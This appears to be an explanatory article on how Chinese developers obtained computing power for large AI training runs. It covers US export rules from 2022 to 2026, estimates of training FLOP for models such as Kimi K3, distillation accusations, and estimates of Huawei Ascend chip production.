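# Chinese-made AI chips and restricted foreign hardware as explanations for the scale of Chinese AI training

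## AI chips, US export rules and the ways a Chinese developer can get computing power

Chinese companies have trained some of the largest AI models, although the United States has restricted sales of the best AI chips to China since October 2022. Observers usually offer two explanations. One is that chips designed in China improved faster than expected. The other is that Chinese developers used restricted foreign hardware anyway, whether smuggled in, built into chips sold under Chinese brands, or accessed remotely in data centres abroad. Both can apply to the same company. In a 2026 AFP explainer carried by The Straits Times, Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, said that Chinese companies still train on cutting-edge Nvidia chips and that Chinese-made chips are "improving fast". The balance between the two affects what export rules can achieve, because tighter enforcement can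 curb smuggling but does little to hold back a capable domestic industry.

### What the chips do

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers and adding up the results. It performs many thousands of arithmetic operations in parallel, while an ordinary processor performs only a few at a time. Nvidia's accelerators grew out of graphics processing units (GPUs), which drew video game graphics, and many people still call any accelerator a "GPU". Engineers count the work in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. An Nvidia H100 can perform about a thousand trillion of them per second.

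Even at that speed, one chip would need centuries to train a large model. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI lab owned by the hedge fund High-Flyer, reported that training its V3 model took 2.788 million chip-hours, which is 318 years on one chip or 58 days on 2,000. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites the chip-hour figure.

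Memory is the other reason for using many chips. A common training method stores about 16 bytes for each of a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. These bytes hold the parameter's value, its latest correction and some running averages. A model with a trillion parameters needs 16 terabytes, 200 times what an H100 holds. So developers split the model and its training text across hundreds or thousands of chips, which have to exchange results at every step and wait for the slowest chip. Fast chips on a slow network spend much of their time idle. Utilisation (MFU), the share of a chip's theoretical speed that goes into the model's own calculations, is often below half even in well-run clusters.

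These demands vary over a model's life. Pre-training, in which a model learns from trillions of pieces of text, needs the most arithmetic and puts the most load on the network, because all the chips work on the same model at once for weeks. Post-training covers the later stages that shape the pre-trained model. In reinforcement learning, for instance, the model writes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters to make the better attempts more likely. Much of the computing goes into writing the attempts, which separate groups of chips can do with little communication between them.

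Inference, or running the finished model to produce answers, needs only enough chips to hold one copy of the model, though a company with more users runs more copies. The chips must read the parameters in use out of memory for every new word, so the limit is often the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory beside the silicon die that carries the chip's circuits. An announcement that a model "runs on" Chinese chips may refer only to inference, and the model may still have been pre-trained on Nvidia chips.

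### The chip families

Nvidia names its chip generations after scientists. The A100 belongs to Ampere, the H100 and related chips to Hopper, and the B200, B300, GB200 and GB300 to Blackwell. Rubin is the generation after Blackwell. Nvidia made three of the chips below, the A800, H800 and H20, only because of the export rules. The technical figures come from Nvidia's specifications, and speeds are relative to the H100.

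| Chip | Speed at 8 bits (H100 = 1) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Link to other chips (GB/s) | Legal sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 0.32 | 2.0 | 600 | until 2022 |
| A800 | 0.32 | 2.0 | 400 | until October 2023 |
| H100 | 1 | 3.35 | 900 | never |
| H800 | 1 | 3.35 | 400 | until October 2023 |
| H20 | 0.15 | 4.0 | 900 | from 2024; needs a licence since April 2025 |
| H200 | 1 | 4.8 | 900 | by licence since January 2026 |
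| B200 | 2.3 | 8.0 | 1,800 | never |

The H20 has about a seventh of the H100's arithmetic speed but faster memory, which makes it poor for pre-training and good for inference.

Huawei, the telecommunications company, is China's leading maker of AI accelerators. Its Ascend 910B was the main domestic alternative to the A100. The 910C combines two 910B-type dies in one package. Unlike the 910 chips, the Ascend 950, the generation for 2026, has circuits for 8-bit floating-point numbers. In September 2026 Huawei brought its next chip forward by nine months, to early 2027, according to The Straits Times. That chip appears to be the Ascend 960, which Huawei's earlier roadmap had scheduled for the end of 2027.

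Several smaller makers compete with Huawei. Cambricon grew out of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Hygon sells accelerators alongside its server processors. A former Nvidia executive founded Moore Threads, and former engineers from Nvidia's rival AMD founded MetaX. Biren is a Shanghai start-up. Kunlunxin began as the chip unit of the search company Baidu, and T-Head is Alibaba's chip unit. Here, a domestic accelerator means one that a Chinese company designs and sells, wherever its parts come from. Most of these companies own no chip factory, so they send their designs to a foundry, which makes the dies, and buy the memory from another supplier.

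Analysts add up such different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s that would supply the same computing capacity. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, bases the conversion on 8-bit operations per second. The choice of number format strongly affects the result. Computers can store a number in 16, 8 or 4 bits, and using fewer bits makes arithmetic faster but less precise. Epoch AI counts a batch of 400 A100s as 126 H100e. But the A100's 8-bit arithmetic works only on whole numbers, so a developer who trains in 8-bit floating point on H100s would have to use 16 bits on A100s. For that developer, the same 400 chips are worth about 63 H100s. The conversion can also understate a chip's capacity, since a B200 is worth 2.3 H100s at 8 bits but about 4.5 if the work tolerates 4-bit numbers, for which the H100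 has no circuits. It also leaves out memory and network speed, so an H800 counts as a full H100 despite its slower links.

### The rules, from 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control office, issued the first controls on 7 October 2022, according to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). They covered chips that exceeded thresholds for both processing power and the speed of links between chips. CSIS reconstructed what went wrong from interviews with officials and industry sources. Officials expected Chinese buyers to fall back on the V100, a chip from 2017, and assumed that Nvidia would need years to design something new for them. But Nvidia's chips contain tiny electrical fuses that let the company switch off defective parts after manufacture. Nvidia blew fuses on the A100 to slow its links below the threshold,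 left its processing power unchanged, and sold the result as the A800. The H800 required minor re-engineering.

Both chips were legal, and close enough to the originals that there was almost no demand for large-scale smuggling while they were on sale, according to reporting by The Information that CSIS cites. Nvidia disclosed more than $9 billion in sales to China for the year to 31 October 2023, though that figure includes chips with little use in AI.

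BIS closed the gap in October 2023 with new thresholds that covered the A800 and H800. Since 17 November 2023, the licence requirement has also depended on where the buyer is based. Guidance from BIS (2026) restates that chips for a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China need a licence even when they are located in another country. A Chinese company therefore needed a licence to buy H100s for its own data centre in Malaysia, but renting time on someone else's H100s was generally lawful.

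Nvidia introduced the H20 in response to the 2023 thresholds. In April 2025 the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on that chip too. The US government reversed course in July 2025, but by then China was restricting H20 imports itself. Epoch AI estimates that China had imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the April requirement, or around 220,000 H100e. The Chinese restrictions make it harder to draw conclusions from low legal sales after mid-2025, since a company that bought few H20s may have lacked permission from its own government.

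BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened the rules again on 15 January 2026. It moved the H200 and comparable chips from a presumption of denial, under which officials refuse a license unless persuaded otherwise, to case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip must have memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second and "total processing performance" (TPP) below 21,000. TPP is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The H200's TPP is about 15,800 and the B200's is about 36,000. The rule does not name Blackwell, but the B200, a Blackwell chip, exceeds both limits and so stays under the presumption of denial. The Straits Times also lists Blackwell and Rubin as barred.

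The licensing rule also limits shipments of a chip model to China and Macau to half the volume shipped to US customers for domestic use, and requires an independent American laboratory to test the chips in the United States before export. According to The Straits Times, the US government also takes 25% of the sales, though the licensing rule contains no such share. *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a note by the law firm Morgan Lewis, describes a parallel rise in US tariffs on chips with the same performance thresholds. The government probably collects its share through this tariff, since the chips have to enter the United States for testing.

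In July 2026 the commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Beijing then began to grant import licences case by case, and ByteDance and Tencent, two of China's largest internet companies, took the first deliveries in August. Each company's US licence was understood to cover up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). On 17 November Nvidia's then interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company had stopped shipping the licensed chips to China; *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) put sales in the latest quarter at $2.4 billion.

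Two days later BIS extended its controls to computing power that Chinese companies use remotely. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), published and in force on 19 November 2026, requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with a US headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. A separate worldwide provision requires a licence when the exporter knows that the chips will go to a data centre, whoever owns it, that supplies "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's analysis, gives the threshold as 12 million TPP, which is about 760 H100s. That is well below the size of a cluster for training a large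 model. The control does not cover recommender systems of the kind that online shops and social media use.

Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Models released before mid-November 2026 were developed under the older rules, when a Chinese developer could rent large numbers of Nvidia chips abroad without the new licence.

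### Five sources of computing power

Under these rules a Chinese developer's computing power can come from five sources, which differ in what they leave behind as evidence.

- Legal purchases are foreign chips that US rules allowed at the time of sale. They keep working after the rules change, so an A100 or H800 in a Chinese data centre in 2026 is no sign of a crime. High-Flyer had acquired more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022, according to Financial Times reporting that CSIS cites.
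- Domestic accelerators are the Ascend line and its Chinese competitors. Their number depends on how many working dies the factories turn out and how much memory the makers can get, and their usefulness for training depends on software and networking as well. Poe Zhao, who founded the publication Hello China Tech, told AFP that training on them "usually takes more time and more engineering".
- Foreign parts inside domestic accelerators are dies from a foundry abroad, or foreign HBM, in a product with a Chinese brand. They overlap with the domestic total. An Ascend chip with a foreign-made die is one chip, and an analyst who adds it to both columns counts it twice.
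- Smuggled chips are restricted chips that someone has physically moved into China in breach of US export rules. Epoch AI divides the trade into diversion, in which chips leave their declared route, and resale to users inside China. An H100 on Chinese soil points here, since the chip was never legal to sell there.
- Offshore rental is the use, over a network, of chips that stand in data centres outside China. The chips never cross the Chinese border, so neither customs records nor counts of smuggled hardware include them. A developer's statement that it trained on H100s fits rental as well as smuggling, unless it also discloses where the machines stood.

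## How large the Chinese training runs were, and what had been forecast

Both explanations assume that Chinese developers trained at a larger scale than analysts expected. Whether that is true depends on the measure. Parameter counts, test results and training computation can grow at very different rates, and only training computation gives a good idea of how many chips a developer needed. Much of the surprise in 2026 was about test results. When the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3 on 16 July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) cited front-end coding tests in which K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

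### Estimating the arithmetic

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token in training, the chips first run the text forward through the model to get a prediction. This takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. They then work backwards from the error to find out how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. The usual approximation follows:

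training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The active parameters matter because a mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many interchangeable blocks, called experts. The other experts take up memory but need no arithmetic for that token.

LongCat 2.0, a model by the Chinese delivery company Meituan, has 1.6 trillion parameters, uses about 48 billion of them per token, and trained on more than 35 trillion tokens, according to Meituan's model card, *LongCat-2.0*. Its training therefore took about 1.0×10²⁵ FLOP (6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion). Tech Buzz China and Cunningham (2026) get the same result in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*. They add that active parameters vary between 33 and 56 billion with the difficulty of the text, which would put the extremes at 0.7 and 1.2×10²⁵ FLOP. If every token had used all 1.6 trillion parameters,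 the run would have taken 3.4×10²⁶ FLOP, 33 times as much.

Tech Buzz China and Cunningham treat the result as an order-of-magnitude estimate because the formula leaves out several kinds of computation. The most important is attention, the step in which a model compares each token with earlier ones, which takes more computation as the text gets longer. According to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard*, with a million tokens of preceding text, DeepSeek's V4-Pro needs 27% of the arithmetic per token that the older V3.2 needed, although V4-Pro has more active parameters. Most of V3.2's computation at that length must therefore have been attention. The omission matters less for pre-training, which developers do mostly on much shorter texts. LongCat's million-token texts made up hundreds of billions of its 35 trillion tokens, a few per cent at most.

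The chip use DeepSeek reported for V3 is roughly consistent with the formula. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.3×10²⁴ FLOP. Dividing that by the reported 2.788 million H800 chip-hours gives about 330 trillion operations per second for each chip. That is a third of an H800's theoretical speed at 16 bits and a sixth at 8 bits, which is believable for a large cluster with slow links.

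Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active. But Moonshot did not disclose the number of training tokens, which the formula requires, or the type and number of chips, as Wallstreetcn's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, a Chinese analysis of the pre-training, notes. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham assume K3 used 35 trillion tokens, as LongCat did, and estimate 2.4×10²⁵ FLOP. The formula alone gives 2.2×10²⁵ with the same inputs. The token count is a larger source of uncertainty. If Moonshot used only 15.5 trillion tokens, as it did for its previous model, K2, the total falls to 1.0×10²⁵, and with 70 trillion it rises to 4.4×10²⁵. K3 would have needed 160 trillion tokens, more than four times LongCat's total, to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, the level at which a 2023 US executive order required developers to report a training run.

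### The largest Chinese runs beside American ones

The table applies the formula to five large Chinese models. The token counts for DeepSeek's models come from *DeepSeek V4*, an online comparison of the company's model generations. V4-Pro's parameter counts come from The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*.

| Model | Release | Total parameters | Active parameters | Tokens | Estimated FLOP |
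|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | 685 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3×10²⁴ |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0×10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | April 2026 (preview) | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7×10²⁴ |
| LongCat 2.0 | June 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 48 billion | over 35 trillion | 1.0×10²⁵ |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | undisclosed; 35 trillion assumed | 2.2×10²⁵ |

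K2 has almost 50% more parameters than V3 but took slightly less compute to train, because it uses fewer of them for each token. Most of the growth in training compute from V3 to V4-Pro came from training on more text.

The table omits some large models for lack of figures. Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max, with 2.4 trillion parameters, within days of K3's release. If it uses 3 to 4% of them per token, as LongCat and K3 do, and was also trained on 35 trillion tokens, its training took between 1.5 and 2.0×10²⁵ FLOP. GLM-5.1, by the Beijing company Zhipu AI, has 754 billion parameters and would stay below 10²⁵ FLOP on the same assumptions. ByteDance keeps its flagship Doubao models closed, so even this kind of guess is impossible, and it could have done a larger training run than any in the table. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) suggests that Doubao Pro, like Grok 3 and Grok 4 from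 the American company xAI, was inefficient for its size.

American runs are larger. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, Grok 4's, took about 5×10²⁶ FLOP. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, the same month as K2, and took roughly 170 times as much computation. K3 came out a year later and still used less than a twentieth of Grok 4's total. This comparison slightly understates K3's total because the formula covers only pre-training. DeepSeek's post-training of V3.2 took more than 10% as much computation as its pre-training. But even if post-training had doubled K3's total, Grok 4 would have taken more than ten times as much.

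The gap looks smaller in other pairs of models. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI estimates 4×10²⁴ FLOP for R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model built on V3, and 4×10²⁵ for o1, the OpenAI model that R1 came close to matching on some tests. The o1 figure is a guess that assumes OpenAI started from GPT-4o and used little compute for post-training. Epoch AI concludes that the gap in training compute between the two countries has grown, "though not dramatically so". It also finds that training compute at the frontier has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so the year-old Grok 4 is a lenient comparison for K3. If American developers kept up that pace, their largest run by July 2026 would have used around 100 times as much compute as K3's.

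None of these totals includes the experiments that come before a final run. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham suggest that the final run may account for a fifth or less of the computing in a development programme. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, of which about $500 million, or a tenth, went on the final runs of released models. If the final run made up a similar share for K3, Moonshot needed between 1×10²⁶ and 2×10²⁶ FLOP to develop it. An explanation of where the chips came from therefore has to cover the experiments too, because a company with only enough computing for the final run could not have worked out what to train.

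### What analysts had forecast

Few numerical forecasts exist of how much compute Chinese developers would use. Forecasts of China's chip output are easier to find, but they leave out foreign hardware. The best test is a trend that Epoch AI fitted to its database of AI models as of 7 January 2025. Epoch AI identified the models that ranked among the ten largest by training compute when released, separately for China and for the rest of the world, and kept the language and multimodal models released since 2018. This left 49 Chinese models and 60 others. Since late 2021, the Chinese models' compute had grown by a factor of 2.9 a year, against 4.8 elsewhere. At that rate, Chinese developers would need about two years to reach the level of the others in January 2025. A different statistical fit gave a factor of 3.5 a year for China, which would shorten the time needed to a year and a half.

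This forecast was an extrapolation, and it has held up well. Starting from DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, Epoch AI's figures imply 1.7×10²⁵ FLOP in mid-July 2026 if training compute grows 2.9-fold a year, and 2.3×10²⁵ if it grows 3.5-fold. The estimates for K3 are 2.2×10²⁵ and 2.4×10²⁵ FLOP, near the upper end of that range.

This result is uncertain for two reasons. V3 may not have been the largest Chinese run of its time, and a higher starting point would raise both projections, making K3 look smaller by comparison. K3's token count is also an assumption, and if K3 used the same 15.5 trillion tokens as K2, it would fall short of the trend. Growth has also varied widely between companies. DeepSeek's training compute tripled in the sixteen months between V3 and V4-Pro, which is slower than the trend, while Moonshot's grew about sevenfold in the year between K2 and K3, much faster than in the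 country as a whole.

US officials were badly wrong in 2022 when they expected Chinese buyers to fall back on the V100. Chinese developers trained models at a larger scale than that forecast implied. If DeepSeek's account is right, its V3 model exceeded that scale using H800s, which had been legal to buy, so it needed neither smuggled nor Chinese-made chips.

Other predictions from the period are too vague to check against the scale of training. In early 2025 CSIS quoted Gerard DiPippo of RAND, another American think tank, who warned that policymakers "shouldn't be surprised when China continues to catch up". His warning was right about capability but included no date or amount of compute. CSIS argued that DeepSeek's gains in performance and cost were in line with existing trends, and that the surprise was that a Chinese lab had made them. It also expected export controls at best to slow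 Chinese efforts, which fits what happened but would also fit many other outcomes.

A week before K3, the research firm SemiAnalysis called Chinese labs "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier", according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. K3 did not strictly disprove this. Early assessments put it level with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and behind Fable 5, and in its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot AI concedes that the model trails both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. But K3 came much closer to the frontier than most readers of SemiAnalysis's claim would have expected.

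A shorter lag would still fall within the historical range. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by four to fourteen months since 2023, and by seven on average, on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that the best Chinese models were behind by "several months or more". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thought in *On Kimi K3, Its Capabilities and Related Discontents* that K3 had reduced the lag in months, but that each month now brought more progress than before. He also expected K3 to do better on benchmarks than in practical use.

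The clearest break with earlier models was in parameter counts. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, by genaiassembling, Moonshot describes most open models as stuck at around a trillion parameters. In April 2026 V4-Pro became the largest model whose parameters anyone could download, at 1.6 trillion. K3 followed three months later at almost twice that size. It was the first downloadable model larger than the original GPT-4, which the blogger scaling01 puts at 1.8 trillion parameters in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026).

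"Faster than expected" is therefore a fair description of parameter counts and, with some reservations, of capability, but not of training FLOP, which grew about as fast as Epoch AI's trend implied. A high parameter count is also weak evidence of a large stock of chips. Wallstreetcn calculates that one copy of K3 at 16 bits takes up 5.56 terabytes, which fits on about 70 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Training needs several times more memory, but in 2021 Nvidia had already run training steps on 3,072 A100s for a dense trillion-parameter model, which used every parameter for every token.

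Training compute grew on trend, but that growth still needs an explanation. Epoch AI's trend starts a year before the first US controls, so its continuation after 2022 means Chinese developers kept finding chips while the rules became stricter.

### More capability from the same chips

If K3 came close to the American frontier with a small fraction of the training compute, hardware alone cannot explain its performance. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) credits Chinese labs with "key architectural and training advances that are now industry standards", made despite significant limits on computing power.

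Sparse architectures are the most visible of these. For each token, a small component of K3 called a router picks 16 of 896 experts. Because the experts specialise, the model can store far more knowledge than a dense model trained with the same compute. LongCat extends this sparsity by placing 135 billion parameters in a table of short word sequences. Looking up an entry takes memory but hardly any arithmetic. Sparse models also have drawbacks. Tokens must travel between the chips that hold different experts, and if the router sends too many tokens to one expert, the chips that hold the others sit idle.

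Moonshot estimates that K3's new attention design, greater sparsity and better training data together make it about 2.5 times as efficient as K2. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* explains that this measures how much a model improves for a given amount of compute. If the figure is right, training a model as good as K3 with K2's methods would have taken around 5.5×10²⁵ FLOP. K3 came out a year after K2, and CSIS cites an Epoch AI estimate that such improvements make AI training about three times as efficient every year, so Moonshot's gain was ordinary for the industry. It helps explain why K3 is better than K2, but does little to explain how Moonshot narrowed the gap with companies that were improving their own methods at the same time.

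*Keeping up with the GPTs* bases its argument on this point. Anthropic alone spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and an efficiency gain closes such a gap only if it helps the poorer labs more. Epoch AI doubts that new methods favour poorer labs, because testing them takes a lot of compute, which gives rich labs an advantage, and some methods work better in larger runs. Chinese researchers might take more risks with unusual designs because they have less compute, but they publish much of what they find, and American labs can copy it.

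Low-precision arithmetic doesn't change the number of FLOPs in a training run, but a chip with the right circuits performs them about twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. DeepSeek trained V3 with 8-bit numbers and moved to 4 bits for the experts in V4. Moonshot also uses 4-bit numbers for K3's parameters but, according to its launch post, trained with them only from fine-tuning onwards. The 4-bit format therefore saves computing time in post-training and inference, while K3's pre-training may have used a higher-precision format. A developer who moves from an H800 to Huawei's 910C, which lacks 8-bit floating point, loses the 8-bit speedup on top of the difference in speed between the two chips.

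The size of a training run also depends on how a company divides its chips between training and serving users. Nathan Lambert, who visited several Chinese labs, argued in Interconnects' *Kimi K3* that they have far less compute than American labs but can put a larger share of it into training, because AI use took off later in China and they have fewer users to serve. This advantage will shrink as Chinese models become more popular. Moonshot had to stop taking new subscriptions after K3's release because it was short of compute.

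A developer can also send a strong model many thousands of questions and train its own model on the answers. People usually call this distillation, although the term originally meant training a small model on a larger one's full set of probabilities for each next word. The strong model's owner has already paid for the trial and error that made the answers good.

Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, is the only method that Epoch AI expects to help compute-poor labs more than rich ones. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples from R1, or around 4 billion tokens, to train smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family. The version with 32 billion parameters scored 94.3% on MATH, a set of competition problems, close to R1's 97.3%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, it scored 62.1%, compared with R1's 71.5%. A version with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 33.8%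 on GPQA Diamond, so the student model still has to be fairly large.

The savings are hard to generalise from such tests. Matching the models distilled from R1 without training on its answers would have taken several times more pre-training compute on GPQA and over a hundred times more on MATH, which suggests that distillation works best on narrow skills. Epoch AI weakly guesses that, over a broad range of tasks, distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold, but less than tenfold. It also thinks that distilled models are more likely to do well on benchmarks and worse elsewhere, and that a lab still has to do its own large-scale reinforcement learning to get strong reasoning.

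### The accusation that Moonshot copied Fable

The US government believes that distillation played a large part in K3. On 22 July 2026, Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of building the model by distilling Anthropic's Fable without permission. He also alleged that Moonshot had used servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips in Thailand to get around export controls (Park, 2026, *White House Alleges Moonshot AI Conducted ‘Covert Industrial Distillation’ of Anthropic’s Fable*). Moonshot had not responded when Park wrote.

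Anthropic had made similar accusations against Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax in February. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the charge that Chinese companies had distilled American models, and argued in the same statement that distillation is common in both countries (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question about the United States*, translation published by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre).

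Several experts doubted that copying could account for K3. Braden Hancock, a researcher at the Laude Institute and co-founder of the start-up Snorkel AI, told TechCrunch that it would be almost impossible to train such a strong model on Fable 5 so quickly, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. The timing supports his view, since Fable 5 had been out for only weeks when K3 appeared and its answers could hardly have shaped K3's pre-training. They could have contributed to post-training, though, which needs much less text. Moonshot could also have used answers from older Claude models, as Anthropic's February accusation implies. Mowshowitz took a middle position and called K3 "somewhat distilled".

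MiniMax allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude, which Epoch AI converts into roughly 100 billion tokens. Nathan Lambert thought that this much text could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. But it is only 0.3% of the 35 trillion tokens assumed for K3, which is too little to replace pre-training.

Distillation could therefore be an alternative to hardware in explaining K3's test results, but much less so in explaining its training scale. However much Moonshot learned from Claude, it still needed chips to pre-train a model with 104 billion active parameters, which takes on the order of 10²⁵ FLOP. Kratsios's allegation about the servers in Thailand is more relevant to the training scale than the one about Fable.

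## Estimates of how many AI chips China makes

Chinese-made chips can explain the training runs only if Chinese factories made enough of them in time. Nobody publishes how many they made. Huawei announces its chips' speeds and release dates but not its output, and SMIC, the Chinese foundry that makes dies for Huawei and Cambricon, does not disclose how many advanced dies it produces. Analysts therefore estimate production from factory capacity and memory supply, and compare the result with market researchers' counts of shipped chips.

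### From wafers to finished chips

A foundry prints many copies of a die on a wafer, a disc of silicon 30 centimetres across, and then cuts them apart. Flaws spoil some of the dies, and the share that works is called the yield. Huawei's 910C needs two working dies and 128 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, which means eight stacks of 16 gigabytes. A packaging firm then joins the dies and the memory, and some of the packages fail. The calculation is:

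working dies = wafers × dies per wafer × yield

finished chips = packaging yield × the smaller of (working dies ÷ 2) and (memory stacks ÷ 8)

Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, estimate that SMIC's capacity for advanced chips would reach 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They call the 2025 figure conservative. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, an earlier article from the same research firm, SemiAnalysis, gave nearly 50,000 for that year.

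If SMIC devoted 5,000 wafers a month to the 910C for a year, about a ninth of that capacity, it would print about 4.8 million dies. This assumes around 80 dies per wafer, since each measures about 665 square millimetres, according to Epoch AI. In May 2025 the brokerage Mizuho Securities estimated a yield of about 30%, according to TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025). That would leave 1.44 million working dies, enough for 720,000 packages of two dies each. If 80% of packages work, as Epoch AI assumes, Huawei would get 576,000 chips, provided it had 5.8 million stacks of memory.

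The table repeats the calculation for other yields and memory supplies.

| Die yield | Unlimited memory | 6 million stacks | 2 million stacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 288,000 chips | 288,000 chips | 200,000 chips |
| 30% | 576,000 chips | 576,000 chips | 200,000 chips |
| 50% | 960,000 chips | 600,000 chips | 200,000 chips |

Huawei's chip output rises in proportion to SMIC's yield only if there is enough memory. With two million memory stacks, Huawei would finish no more chips even if SMIC more than tripled its yield.

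Yield depends heavily on die size. If flaws fall at random, the share of dies without a flaw is e^(−DA), where D is the number of flaws per unit of area and A is the area of the die. Epoch AI gives the example of a Huawei phone processor with a die of 137 square millimetres. If 70% of these dies work, the same density of flaws would leave only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies intact.

This probably explains why Huawei made the dies smaller in its next chip. The Ascend 950 has two dies of about 400 square millimetres each. About 143 of them fit on a wafer, and at the density of flaws that gives the 910C's dies a 30% yield, 48% of them would work. One wafer would then supply 34 chips instead of 12. (Makers can also rescue some flawed dies by switching off the damaged part, so real yields may be better than the formula predicts.)

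The number of wafers that SMIC allocates to AI chips is harder to estimate than its total capacity. SMIC also makes Huawei's phone processors, and Patel and colleagues point out that small dies make better business sense while yields are poor. They estimate that a single-digit percentage of SMIC's advanced capacity would be enough for more than a million Ascend dies, and that all of it would produce tens of millions a year. Huawei is also building its own factories. If an estimate of the allocation is off by a factor of two, the resulting estimate of the number of dies will be too.

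This uncertainty about dies may not matter much for 2025 and 2026, because a shortage of memory may limit production first. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million of the older 910Bs, more than Huawei had memory for. For 2026 they forecast about 300,000 910Cs if Huawei had to rely on Chinese-made memory, and over five million if memory were not a constraint.

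Much of the memory in the chips Huawei had already built came from a stockpile of foreign HBM. To estimate how much is left, Epoch AI starts with the roughly 13 million stacks that Chinese companies bought before US controls on HBM took effect, and assumes that Huawei got 80% of them, or 10.4 million. Huawei's production in late 2024 and 2025, roughly 300,000 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs with eight, would have used 7.6 million stacks, including packaging losses. The remaining 2.8 million would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. Patel and colleagues also give a figure of 13 million stacks, so the two estimates are not independent, and an error in that figure would skew both in the same direction.

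### Forecasts and outcomes

The best-known official forecast was far too low. On 12 June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the US Commerce Department's under secretary for export controls, told a congressional hearing that Huawei could make just 200,000 Ascend chips that year (Bloomberg Law, *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025*, 2025). He was confirming a figure that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had mentioned earlier. When a congressman asked whether it covered Huawei alone or all Chinese AI chips, Kessler replied that Huawei's capacity would be "at or below 200,000" (Wccftech, *China's Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*). He also warned against a false sense of security, because China was catching up quickly.

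Later estimates are about four times the 200,000 figure, which Patel and colleagues called "significantly off the mark". They counted 507,000 Ascends in 2024 and expected 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 would be 910Cs. Epoch AI estimates 800,000 for 2025. The market research firm IDC counted about 812,000 Huawei chips shipped in China that year, according to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. A month before Kessler spoke, Mizuho had forecast 700,000, only 14% below IDC's count.

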